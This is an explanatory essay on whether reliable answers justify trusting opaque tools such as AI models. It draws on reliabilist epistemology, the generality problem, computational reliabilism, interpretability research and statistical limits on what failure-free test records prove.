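# Does it matter how a tool reaches its answers if the answers are reliable?

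## The question, and what "reliable" means

Whether it matters how a tool reaches its answers, if the answers are reliable, is a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. It also comes up in medicine, engineering and mathematics when people use a method that works before anyone can explain why. The question has become more pressing because AI systems now answer hard questions by processes that even their makers cannot follow in detail. Some people think good results are enough, while others think a tool can be right for the wrong reasons and will then fail on cases nobody has tried.

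Both views appear in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine about language models that write out intermediate text before they answer. The essayist separately interviewed Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at the AI company OpenAI. Mitchell said "it depends" when asked how much it matters whether anyone can observe and validate the process inside such a model. She gave the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, which relies on complicated statistical associations. "We don't know what they are, but they seem to work," she said. But she also wants "the right answer for the right reason", because people can't trust the tool otherwise. Bubeck finds it more productive to discuss what the models can do than to discount a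 success because of how the model got there.

AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is a good example because it has been so successful. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Claus Beisbart (2026) recounts that it won its field's regular prediction contest in 2018, that a second version did far better in 2020, and that this version has since predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction of the predictions are highly accurate. So it seems fair to say, Beisbart writes, that people are justified in believing the next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation. He then asks whether they really are. The inference from "it has worked" to "it will work" depends heavily on which cases it has worked on and which cases it is expected to work on.

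### A rate over a stated set of cases

Reliability is the share of cases in which a tool is right. For a set of cases S,

reliability on S = (cases in S that the tool gets right) ÷ (all cases in S).

A definition of reliability has to specify the set of cases the tool is used on. Suppose an accounts office uses a program to read the amount due from incoming invoices. The program is right on 99% of typed invoices and 60% of handwritten ones. If a share *w* of the invoices is typed, its overall reliability is 0.99*w* + 0.60(1 − *w*). When 95% are typed, that is about 97%. If the office then takes on a client whose suppliers write by hand, and half the invoices are now handwritten, reliability drops to 79.5% even though the program hasn't changed.

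The mix of invoices can also change which program scores higher. A rival program that reads 90% of typed and 85% of handwritten invoices correctly scores clearly lower than the first program on the old post, where it gets just under 90% right, and clearly higher on the new post, where it gets 87.5% right. The two programs tie when about 74% of the invoices are typed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with many steps), where the agents' ranking and the decision whether to use them vary with the sample of tasks and the mix of difficulty.

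Gaps of this size turn up in current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, made up of 136 tasks in four versions each. Its strictest score is the chance that a model gets all sixteen answers right when it tries each of a task's four versions four times. By this measure, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks and 69.9% on tasks that require looking at a picture. On single tries across all the questions, the same model was right 95.6% of the time, so the figure also depends on what one counts as a case. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so 69.9% doesn't estimate how the model does on the pictures people ordinarily show it.

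Kelly and colleagues give some reason to doubt that we can guess from experience which cases will be hard for a tool. Their human volunteers did worst on the mathematical questions (76% right) and best on the visual ones (84%). The order was reversed for the models, which got 98% right on mathematics and 83% on vision. Only the order is comparable, because the people and the models answered different selections of questions.

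Reliability also depends on the conditions of use. When the same researchers reduced the amount of reasoning that Gemini 4 Carbon does before it answers, its score on the mathematical tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on the visual tasks barely changed. A figure for "Gemini 4 Carbon" that omits the setting is therefore incomplete. Engineering standards have long included such conditions. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US standards agency NIST adopts an international definition of reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. NIST also asks developers to pair every accuracy figure with a realistic test set that represents the expected use.

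Engineers often use "reliable" to mean more than a rate of right answers. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency over repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm a failure does. They want more than an average success rate because two agents with the same average can differ in consistency. For example, one agent might succeed 80% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on four tasks out of five and always fails on the fifth. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the success rate on a task. The first agent scores 0.36 and the second scores 1. Users of the second agent can learn which task not to give it.

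Part of this wider sense can be defined in terms of the narrow one. Rabanser and colleagues compute robustness as the success rate on altered cases divided by the success rate on the original cases, so it is a ratio of two reliabilities in the narrow sense. Severity can't be defined this way, because a misread invoice and a deleted database each count as one error. The success rate is still the place to start in judging whether a tool's answers can be relied on, provided that we state which cases it covers and remember that some errors do more harm than others.

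### The record, the answer and the mechanism

A person deciding whether to rely on a tool can examine its track record, the particular answer it gave, or the mechanism that produced that answer. People arguing about AI often shift from one of these to another.

A tool's record consists of its observed successes and failures, in tests and in use. People infer the tool's reliability on future cases from this finite record. The difference is easy to miss when a tool has produced many answers. AlphaFold has made 200 million predictions, but only those that somebody has compared with a measured structure belong to its record.

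The inference is weakest when the cases change. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which people trained or tested a tool and the cases on which they use it, such as the office's new client. In a podcast interview, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell explains that a request is "in distribution" if it resembles the model's training data and "out of distribution" if it is wholly different. She adds that with today's language models it is hard to know which kind a request is, because outsiders do not know what was in the training data. Test scores have a similar limitation. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. The discussion of changed conditions covers how AlphaFold-type models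 perform on proteins unlike their training data.

Checking a single answer is different from judging whether a tool is reliable. A clerk can look at the invoice to see whether the amount is right, a biologist can determine the protein's structure in the laboratory, and a programmer can run the code. These checks don't require a record of the tool's past answers, and they work even if the tool is usually wrong. However, they provide little evidence about whether its next answer will be right.

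A tool's mechanism is the process that turns its input into its output. The invoice program might look for the word "total" and read the number beside it, or it might pick the largest number on the page. On most typed invoices both procedures give the same amount, so an office could use the program for a long time with very few errors and not learn which procedure it uses. But if a supplier also prints the customer's credit limit on the invoice, and the limit is larger than the total, the second procedure will give the wrong amount.

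If a programmer wrote the tool, someone can simply read the code to find out how it reaches its answers. A trained model has no such code to read. Its makers choose a general design and a body of examples, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the outputs are good. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company's researchers design the rules of training, not the behaviours that emerge from it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, repeats his colleague Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". He also writes that nobody knows, at a specific level, why a model chooses certain words over others.

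The blogger kripken (2026) observes that people understand what a neural network is for and the simple arithmetic each unit does, but not the algorithms in between. Researchers have worked out the mechanism in a few cases. The OpenAI team trained small models with most of their connections set to zero and had them close a piece of quoted text in Python code, where a string that opens with a single quotation mark must end with one. They found a handful of connections that detect the opening mark, record whether it is single or double, and copy that type to the end. This circuit still did the task when the team removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted those few connections. These models were much smaller than the leading ones, and large parts of even these remain unexplained.

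A tool is opaque when its users or makers cannot follow how it works. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* adopts a more exact definition, given by the philosopher Paul Humphreys in 2009. It says that a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that bear on knowledge. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time. A written invoice program is opaque to the clerk but transparent to the programmer, while a trained one is likely to be opaque to both, at least until somebody works out how it operates. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) stresses that the obstacle can be practical, such as the effort needed to follow every step in time for the decision. By this measure, other people's minds are also opaque, and so is much of what happens in one's own brain.

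Some AI models print their reasoning before the answer. That text is also output from the model, and we need evidence to tell whether it describes how the model reached its answer.

### Three positions

Bubeck's remarks fit the position that results are enough. People who hold it may still find mechanisms interesting, but they claim that a tool's usefulness, and the reasonableness of relying on it, don't depend on an explanation of how it works. Physicists used Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by running a calculation many times with random numbers, even where nobody could in practice follow all the steps. Crooked Timber credits Humphreys with seeing that neural networks might raise the same issues. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, defends a philosophical version of the position for science, arguing that trust in AI-based research does not require full transparency.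 But "results" can mean a tool's record or its individual answers, and a person could accept an appeal to either one and reject an appeal to the other. The appeal to AlphaFold is to its record. The Quanta essayist, who sums up the attitude as embracing the models and just verifying the results, is describing checks on individual answers.

Other people care just as much about results, but also care about the mechanism because it bears on future results. Mitchell's "so you can trust these things" is an example of this view. In the podcast she describes a student who has memorised a textbook problem with its solution and is lost when the problem changes slightly. The student's first answer was right, but memorising it didn't help with the next problem. She hopes that research into the inner workings of AI models will show what they can and cannot do and what mistakes they are likely to make.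 Amodei worries about behaviour that no test has yet brought out. He argues that without knowledge of the mechanism, developers can neither predict such behaviour well nor rule it out, and that this keeps AI away from uses where a few mistakes would do great harm. In medicine, *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) links the problem of opacity to two goals it may undermine: that a model should work beyond the cases it came from, and that doctor and machine should decide well together.

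The dispute between these two positions is largely factual. It depends on whether looking inside a tool reveals failures that its track record does not, and on how often checking the answer itself makes it unnecessary to know how the tool reached it.

Others care about the mechanism for its own sake. Mitchell sympathizes with this view too. She recalls asking a panel of scientists, who had been praising AI's promise for weather prediction and genetics, whether it would contribute to human understanding of the world, and being told, "Why should we care about that?" She found this dispiriting, because a drive to understand is one of the reasons people do science. In an interview quoted by Crooked Timber, the mathematician Terence Tao likened AI tools to a helicopter that takes the traveller to the destination without the benefits of the journey. Collas (2026) goes further, calling theorems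 and proofs the residue of mathematical work and human understanding its real product. Someone who thinks this way can accept that a tool is never wrong and still want to know how it works.

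## Whether a good record is enough to justify belief

The view that results are enough resembles reliabilism, the view in epistemology that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. Alvin Goldman (1979) gave the version that philosophers discuss most in *What Is Justified Belief?* If he is right, a biologist could be justified in believing AlphaFold's next prediction without any idea how AlphaFold reached it.

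### Goldman's theory

Goldman wanted to explain why people consider some beliefs justified and others not. He began with proposals based only on the belief itself, and found counterexamples to all of them. In one, a man believes a very complex mathematical truth, which he can't be wrong about because it could not have been false. But he isn't justified in believing it if he reached it through utterly confused reasoning. Goldman concluded that justification depends on what causes a belief.

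Goldman compared the causes of justified and unjustified beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization lead to unjustified beliefs and are often wrong. Perception, memory and good reasoning lead to justified beliefs, most of which are true. He therefore proposed that a belief's justification depends on how reliable the process behind it is, meaning how much it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. The process needn't be perfect, and justification comes in degrees. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing it is a goat than someone who glimpses it far away.

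Goldman faults Nelson for how he reached his answer, even though the answer is right, so Goldman's position is not quite that results are enough. But he denies that the believer must be able to see or explain what makes the process a good one. For instance, many people remember facts but have forgotten the evidence for them. If the evidence was compelling, Goldman thinks they are still justified, even if they can't defend the belief when asked. He also thinks that animals and young children have justified beliefs, though they have no views about where their beliefs come from.

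Goldman left open what the "tendency" of a process to produce truths means, and this matters a good deal for AI. It could mean how often the process produces truths in the actual long run, or how often it would do so in situations that may never arise. He thought ordinary usage is vague here because people assume that the share of truths they have observed will stay about the same in both. That is a fair description of how people think, but someone who wonders whether an AI system will keep working is asking whether that assumption is true.

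Goldman also saw that reliability alone could not justify a belief. Suppose Jones has accurate memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at that age and later developed pseudo-memories. Jones goes on believing his memories anyway. His memory is reliable, but his belief doesn't seem justified. Goldman therefore added the condition that the believer must have no other reliable process available that would have led him to drop the belief. Jones fails this condition because he could have taken his parents' word into account.

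### Norman and Truetemp

Laurence BonJour's *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980) describes Norman, whose clairvoyance is completely reliable on certain subjects under normal conditions. He has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance, or for or against his having it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. He has no other information about where the President is. A reliabilist seems bound to call the belief justified. BonJour thought it was irrational because, from Norman's own point of view, it is no better than a hunch.

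Keith Lehrer described a similar case in *Theory of Knowledge* (1990). A surgeon implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head without telling him. The device measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp has no idea why he thinks about the temperature so often, and he never checks a thermometer. He now thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer concluded that Truetemp has correct information but doesn't know that it is 104 degrees, because he has no idea that his thoughts about the temperature are accurate.

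Goldman's extra condition doesn't clearly deal with these cases, because neither man is ignoring any evidence. We could fault Norman for not noticing that he couldn't identify where his belief came from, but the same standard might also count against people who have forgotten their evidence, whom Goldman wants to protect. Other philosophers reject the verdicts. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues that BonJour relies on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility. Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, objects to the assumption that a person's own perspective is easy to separate from that person's psychological processes.

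We don't need to settle this to apply these cases to users of AI, because most users are better placed than Norman in that they can usually point to some record. Goldman discusses this difference in a note, where he imagines a world in which a benevolent demon makes wishes come true, so that wishful thinking is reliable. He is unsure whether beliefs formed by wishful thinking would be justified in that world. But he sees no problem in calling them justified if people had learned from experience that wishful thinking works and relied on it for that reason.

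In the office with the invoice program, one clerk has compared the program's figures with the paper invoices for a year, while a new colleague simply copies the figures from the screen. The program is equally reliable for both of them, but only the first clerk has grounds to think so. The colleague is in much the same position as Truetemp. When the office takes on the client with handwritten invoices, the program becomes much less reliable on the invoices the office receives. In the first week, before anyone has noticed the errors, the first clerk still has a year of good results as evidence for trusting it.

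So a user can lack grounds for thinking a reliable tool is reliable, or still have decent grounds after it has stopped being reliable. The Norman and Truetemp cases give us reason not to trust a system without looking at its record or someone else's assessment of it. They don't show that a user who has the record must also understand how the system works, but the user still has to explain why the record is relevant to the case at hand.

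### Which record?

That explanation is harder to give than it looks because of the generality problem, which Conee and Feldman (1998) stated most fully in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. In their example, a woman called Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. A particular series of events, from the light on the leaves to the activity in her brain, causes her to believe that there is a maple nearby. This series happens only once, so it has no success rate of its own, and its reliability has to come from a type of process that can occur many times. But the series belongs to endlessly many types. One is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. Another is recognizing a maple by its leaf shape, which is more reliable. A third is identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable, although here the obstruction is a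 pane of glass. A reliabilist has to say which type determines whether Smith's belief is justified.

The same thing happens with an image classifier. Suppose a doctor photographs a mole on the sole of a patient's foot with a phone, and a program classifies the mole as harmless. The makers have tested the program on 10,000 photographs of moles, with these (invented) results:

| Type of process | Test photographs | Right | Reliability |
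|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a photograph of a mole | 10,000 | 9,200 | 92% |
| Classifying a phone photograph of a mole | 2,000 | 1,640 | 82% |
| Classifying a phone photograph of a mole on the sole of the foot | 50 | 30 | 60% |

All three rows describe what the program has just done. The figures don't conflict, since each covers a different set of photographs. Each type of process covers a set of cases, and its reliability is how often it gives the right answer in those cases. Choosing a type therefore means choosing a set of cases. A doctor who says that the program is 92% reliable has chosen one, perhaps without noticing.

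The doctor can't simply use the narrowest set, because there is no natural place to stop narrowing it. The next row could take in the patient's age, then the make of the phone, then the lighting. Goldman noted that a type can be so narrow that it has only one instance, in which case its reliability is either 100% or 0%. Long before that point, there are too few cases for a precise estimate, and even fifty photographs support only a rough one. The broad set has plenty of cases but mixes together photographs that may differ in ways that affect reliability.

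Conee and Feldman looked for a principled way to choose a type of process, found none, and concluded that the prospects for a solution were "worse than bleak". Everyday categories are too coarse, because a brief glance is enough to see that there is a tree in the yard but not to see how many leaves it has. Scientific categories don't pick out a single type either, since Smith's process is electrochemical, perceptual and visual, and each of these is a respectable kind of process. The context of a conversation usually doesn't help. Someone who remarks that Smith knows there is a maple outside probably has no type of process in mind.

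One of their examples shows why the choice of type matters. Smith and Jones both look at an elm leaf with a distinctive pattern of tiny notches, which in practice only elms have. Smith knows what elms look like. Jones believes in a numerology on which the magic number for elms is nine. He counts the notches, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. If the relevant type is "going from exactly this sight to the belief that this is an elm", both of them are perfectly reliable. They differ in reliability only over a wider set that includes other leaves, where Jones would presumably go wrong. We could not tell Smith's expertise from Jones's numerology using a record confined to such elm leaves.

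The philosopher Michael Bishop argues that this problem arises for anyone, reliabilist or not, who takes the reliability of the process behind a belief as a reason to hold it, because that process belongs to many types with different success rates. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replies that there is a generality problem specific to process reliabilism, and disputes Bishop's use of his examples. Whoever is right, the doctor still can't appeal to the program's record without some reason to think that 92% fits her patient's case better than 60% does.

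The doctor can still choose sensibly without a general rule. She might know that skin on the sole looks different from skin elsewhere, or that the makers trained the program mainly on pictures from specialist cameras. She can use such facts to judge which differences between photographs are likely to matter, but a count of successes and failures doesn't include them. So even someone who relies on a record needs to know something else about the tool or the cases.

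### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a form of reliabilism for computers in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They called it computational reliabilism and applied it to computer simulations. As Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, summarize it, a person is justified in believing a result if the belief comes from a reliable computational process. Durán and Formanek named four sources of evidence that a process is reliable:

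- methods of verification and validation, such as comparing results with data
- robustness analysis
- the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge

People can assess most of this without following the computation. But Schmidt and Blatt point out that Durán and Formanek also require people to give explicit reasons for thinking the process reliable. Goldman did not require this. The requirement protects Durán and Formanek's theory against the counterexamples of Norman and Truetemp, who could give no such reasons.

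Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the theory to medicine and argued that transparency can't justify belief in the way its supporters want. Suppose a second program draws a heat map of the parts of a photograph that supposedly led the mole classifier to its answer. The doctor then needs a reason to believe the heat map. The program that drew it may have left out relevant variables, and she can't follow its workings any better than the classifier's. An explanation of the heat map would raise the same problem. This is a good argument against trusting an explanation merely because it looks convincing. It is weaker against explanations that people can test by experiment, as OpenAI's researchers did with the circuit for closing quotation marks.

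Durán and Jongsma also say that a tool's reliability can give a doctor good reason to believe a diagnosis, but that deciding what to do about it takes further deliberation, which raises questions about responsibility and the patient's own choices.

Durán has since widened the theory. Schmidt and Blatt quote a 2025 article in which he says that the process whose reliability matters includes both the algorithm and the setting in which people design, use and maintain it. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". He takes reliability to be a system's propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up. Evidence for this propensity comes from what he calls reliability indicators, which he sorts into three types. Some concern technical performance, such as error rates, the handling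 of data and validation against the results of earlier patients. Others concern the scientific concepts, theories and expert knowledge built into the system. The third type is social, such as attempts to replicate the results and debates about whether they fit with what a field already accepts.

Durán's main illustration is a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted. The network scored 0.954 on a measure called AUC, where 1 means perfect separation of the two groups and 0.5 is no better than guessing. To check that the network wasn't just memorizing photographs, Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and trained it again. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would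 give. Durán grants that by most technical standards the network looks reliable. But he denies that its result justifies believing that a person is a criminal, because crime depends on laws, courts and social conditions, none of which figured in the network.

Durán's verdict is surely right, but someone who judges tools by their track records could reach it too. The test showed that the network could reproduce the labels in one collection of photographs, which is too narrow a record to support Wu and Zhang's conclusion about criminals in general. Durán himself wonders whether the network would have scored as well on a larger and more diverse set. The scientific indicators add a reason to doubt the network's reliability before anyone has collected such a set.

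A harder problem for Durán is what to do when the indicators conflict. He acknowledges that they have no fixed weights, that their relevance depends on the context, and that he has no complete answer about such conflicts. Conee and Feldman had objected to a similar proposal for the generality problem, which picked out the relevant type of process by balancing several flexible constraints. They replied that anyone free to adjust the weights case by case can get whatever verdict seemed right beforehand. The indicators are a useful list of things to look into, and most scientific judgement probably works this way. But they don't yet provide a test that could settle a dispute between two people who weigh them differently.

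Reasons for trusting a tool are most convincing when one of them is an independent check. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) discuss the network of radio telescopes that produced the first image of a black hole's shadow. Its data are so sparse that many very different images would fit them. The analysis is also slow, and the team didn't publish the image from its 2018 observations of that black hole until 2024. Machine learning could speed this up. Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers can trust it where they can check its results by other methods, and that there is then little need to look inside it. They are more worried about some conventional simulations of hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy. Modellers don't fully understand these simulations, and a learning system that depends on them would inherit their faults.

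### Users and stakes

Schmidt and Blatt accept much of computational reliabilism, but argue that its founders were wrong about what has to be reliable. They think it is the process that leads to a person's belief, including what the person does with the output. Their example is a robot that helps the police explore dangerous buildings. An inexperienced officer who sees the output "door, 100%" might conclude that there is no doubt about the door, while an officer who knows the system's limits would be more careful.

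The robot also draws a map of radiation levels. Its makers designed the map for radiation from solid objects, so it can mislead in a contaminated laboratory. Suppose the robot takes 90 readings from solid objects, of which 89 are right, and 10 from contaminated rooms, of which only 4 are right. If an officer believes every reading, she will be right 93% of the time. A second officer, who knows about the limitation and sets aside the readings from contaminated rooms, will be right in 89 cases out of 90, or about 99%. The second officer uses the same robot but has a more reliable way of forming beliefs, because she knows when to ignore it.

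Schmidt and Blatt also ask how much reliability is enough. They use a well-known pair of cases. You drive past a bank on a Friday, see long queues and decide to come back the next day, because you remember the bank being open on Saturdays. If a late deposit would cost you only a small fine, it seems fair to say that you know the bank will be open. If it would be disastrous, you ought to check the opening hours first, although your evidence is the same. On this view, the moral and practical stakes raise the standard for knowledge.

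Philosophers disagree about that. Some say that the stakes affect what you should do and leave what you know untouched. For the user of a tool it makes little difference, as a simple calculation shows. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, *g* the gain from acting on a right answer and *h* the harm from acting on a wrong one. If doing nothing has no cost or benefit, acting is worthwhile on average only when

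*p* > *h* ÷ (*g* + *h*).

If acting on a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, the answer must have a better than 90% chance of being right to be worth acting on. If the harm is 99 times the gain, the chance must be better than 99%. A record that is good enough for sorting holiday photographs may therefore be far too weak for a radiation map, and nobody can tell from the record alone how reliable the tool needs to be.

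Most users can't carry out such an assessment on their own. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want institutions to certify AI systems together with the training of the people who use them. A certifier would need what they call a construction model, which lists the system's main parts, the important design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. This brings back a little of the transparency that computational reliabilism was supposed to make unnecessary, though a certifier could have a complete construction model and still not know how a trained network turns a particular image into an answer.

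### Instruments, experts and colleagues

People have long relied on thermometers and specialists they don't understand. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that this doesn't support relying on AI in the same way, because AI isn't comparable to either. He accepts that scientists can be justified in trusting deep learning, the method behind most current AI, but argues that the justification can't take any of the familiar forms.

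He starts with the record. The success of deep learning in general tells a scientist very little about a particular model, partly because nobody has counted the failed attempts. The model's own test results are more relevant, but developers often end up with many models that do equally well in testing and behave very differently in use. A scientist who looks only at the scores has no way to tell which of these models she has. (How this happens is a matter for the discussion of changed conditions.)

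Scientists can trust an instrument because physical law connects its output to what it measures. In a Geiger counter, for example, a radioactive particle passing through gas in a strong electric field sets off a cascade of charge. Scientists don't need to know the law. Galileo improved his telescopes although nobody at the time had an adequate theory of how lenses bend light. Once people have found the conditions under which such an instrument works, physical law ensures that it keeps working under them. A simulation has no such physical connection to what it simulates, but scientists can justify its equations and the methods for solving them. Duede argues that a deep learning model has neither kind of support, because no law connects its output with the world and nobody can state the principles it has learned.

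The telescope is a difficult example for people who think that users must always understand how a tool works. It also shows that a good record is enough only if it gives us reason to expect good results in untried cases. If mercury expands regularly between 10 and 20 degrees, and between 20 and 30, we can expect it to do much the same at 25.5 degrees, even if nobody has tried that temperature. With a trained network, we have less reason to assume that good answers on two photographs guarantee a good answer on a third that looks to us as if it lies between them.

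Experts give reasons for their claims. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word because the mathematician has a good reputation and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. Duede says this is acceptable only because somebody has evaluated the proof. If a neural network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can evaluate them as mathematicians evaluate a proof. The methods available in 2022 could at best estimate how an output would change if the input changed a little. Duede expected such methods to lead to a new kind of justification, with researchers running experiments on models much as they do on nature. OpenAI's experiments on small models fit this description, but they don't yet give users of the leading models the physicist's assurance that somebody has evaluated the reasons.

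Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, points out that no single member of a large research team can vouch for the whole result, so each has to trust the others. This trust is more than reliance, since a colleague who fakes data betrays you in a way that a broken instrument can't. Koskinen says that scientists have been able to depend on instruments they don't understand because somebody trustworthy does understand them and takes responsibility for them. With opaque AI, nobody can fully fill that role, and the AI can't answer for itself.

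Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen asks too much of the responsible person. Peters thinks it is enough if developers can design, monitor and control a system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He points out that parents are responsible for the damage a three-year-old does, although they don't fully understand what goes on in the child's head. He argues that researchers also have limited insight into their own thinking, and the reasons they give may be rationalizations. If responsibility required a full grasp of the process, nobody, including the researchers themselves, could take responsibility for their conclusions.

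The example of the child is weaker than the comparison with researchers. Parents may have to pay for a broken window, but this doesn't mean they can vouch for what the child says, and Koskinen requires somebody who can vouch for a result. The comparison with researchers addresses that requirement. Scientists accept the work of colleagues whose minds are opaque, and Peters suggests that peer review, training and replication exist partly for this reason. He thinks similar outside checks could make opaque AI trustworthy too, but allows that the checks developers now impose on AI, and the bodies that audit it, may not yet match those scientists apply to each other.

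## How much a record without failures proves

Outside checks on an opaque tool are mostly trials, in which auditors or developers run the tool many times and count its failures. Even the best result, no failures at all, doesn't prove that the tool never fails, but we can use it to calculate how often the tool might still fail.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tool fails with probability *p* on each trial, whatever happened on the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes, so we can look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

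(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

If a tool has no failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. If people use the tool a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.3% means 3,000 failures a day. The actual rate may be far lower, but 1,000 trials are too few to show that.

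Doctors use the rule for complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for samples of more than 30 patients and ask surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done an operation 50 times without a serious complication can't rule out a risk of about 6%.

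The bound is not a best guess at the failure rate. Nor does it mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower. To get a probability of that kind, we have to say how likely we thought the various failure rates were before the trials began, which is the Bayesian approach. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer it. They consider an observer who starts with no idea how reliable a program is and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

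*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing, and only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. A record without failures therefore supports predictions about a period roughly as long as the record, and not much longer unless the observer had other reasons to trust the program.

### What the rule assumes

According to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*, the rule of three requires independent trials with only two possible outcomes and a constant probability of failure. Suppose the accounts office tests its program on 1,000 invoices from 20 suppliers, each with its own template. If the program reads either all or none of the invoices on a given template, the office has in effect run 20 trials. It can conclude only that the program fails on less than about 14% of templates.

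The trials also have to resemble the tool's ordinary use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to calculate its reliability at one site from its record at another. (The next section deals with what goes wrong when the cases differ.)

The tool must also stay the same. Developers usually repair a program after it fails, and the repair may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. Someone who relies only on the record of failures would need another long run without failures after each repair to be confident that the repair had worked. The same is true of an AI model whose developer updates it every few weeks. The old version's record is evidence about the new one only if we have reason to think the two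 behave alike.

Finally, a record with no known failures proves less if reviewers miss some wrong answers. If they catch only half of them, the bound doubles from 3 ÷ *n* to 6 ÷ *n*. This is easy to forget with fluent AI systems, whose wrong answers can look much like their right ones.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers ran into these limits long before modern AI. Civil aviation commonly requires that a critical system have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The requirement is reasonable because, according to Littlewood and Strigini, even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

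By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets this requirement. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), did a similar calculation at NASA for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait, on average, about 1.1 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

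Butler and Finelli then asked whether testers could reach the required reliability faster by finding and removing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after testers removed its first bug and on fewer than 0.1% after they removed its sixth. If this trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Each bug takes longer to find than the one before because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running.

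Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that one reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. For the same reason, agreement among three AI models is weaker evidence than it seems, especially if their developers trained them on much the same text.

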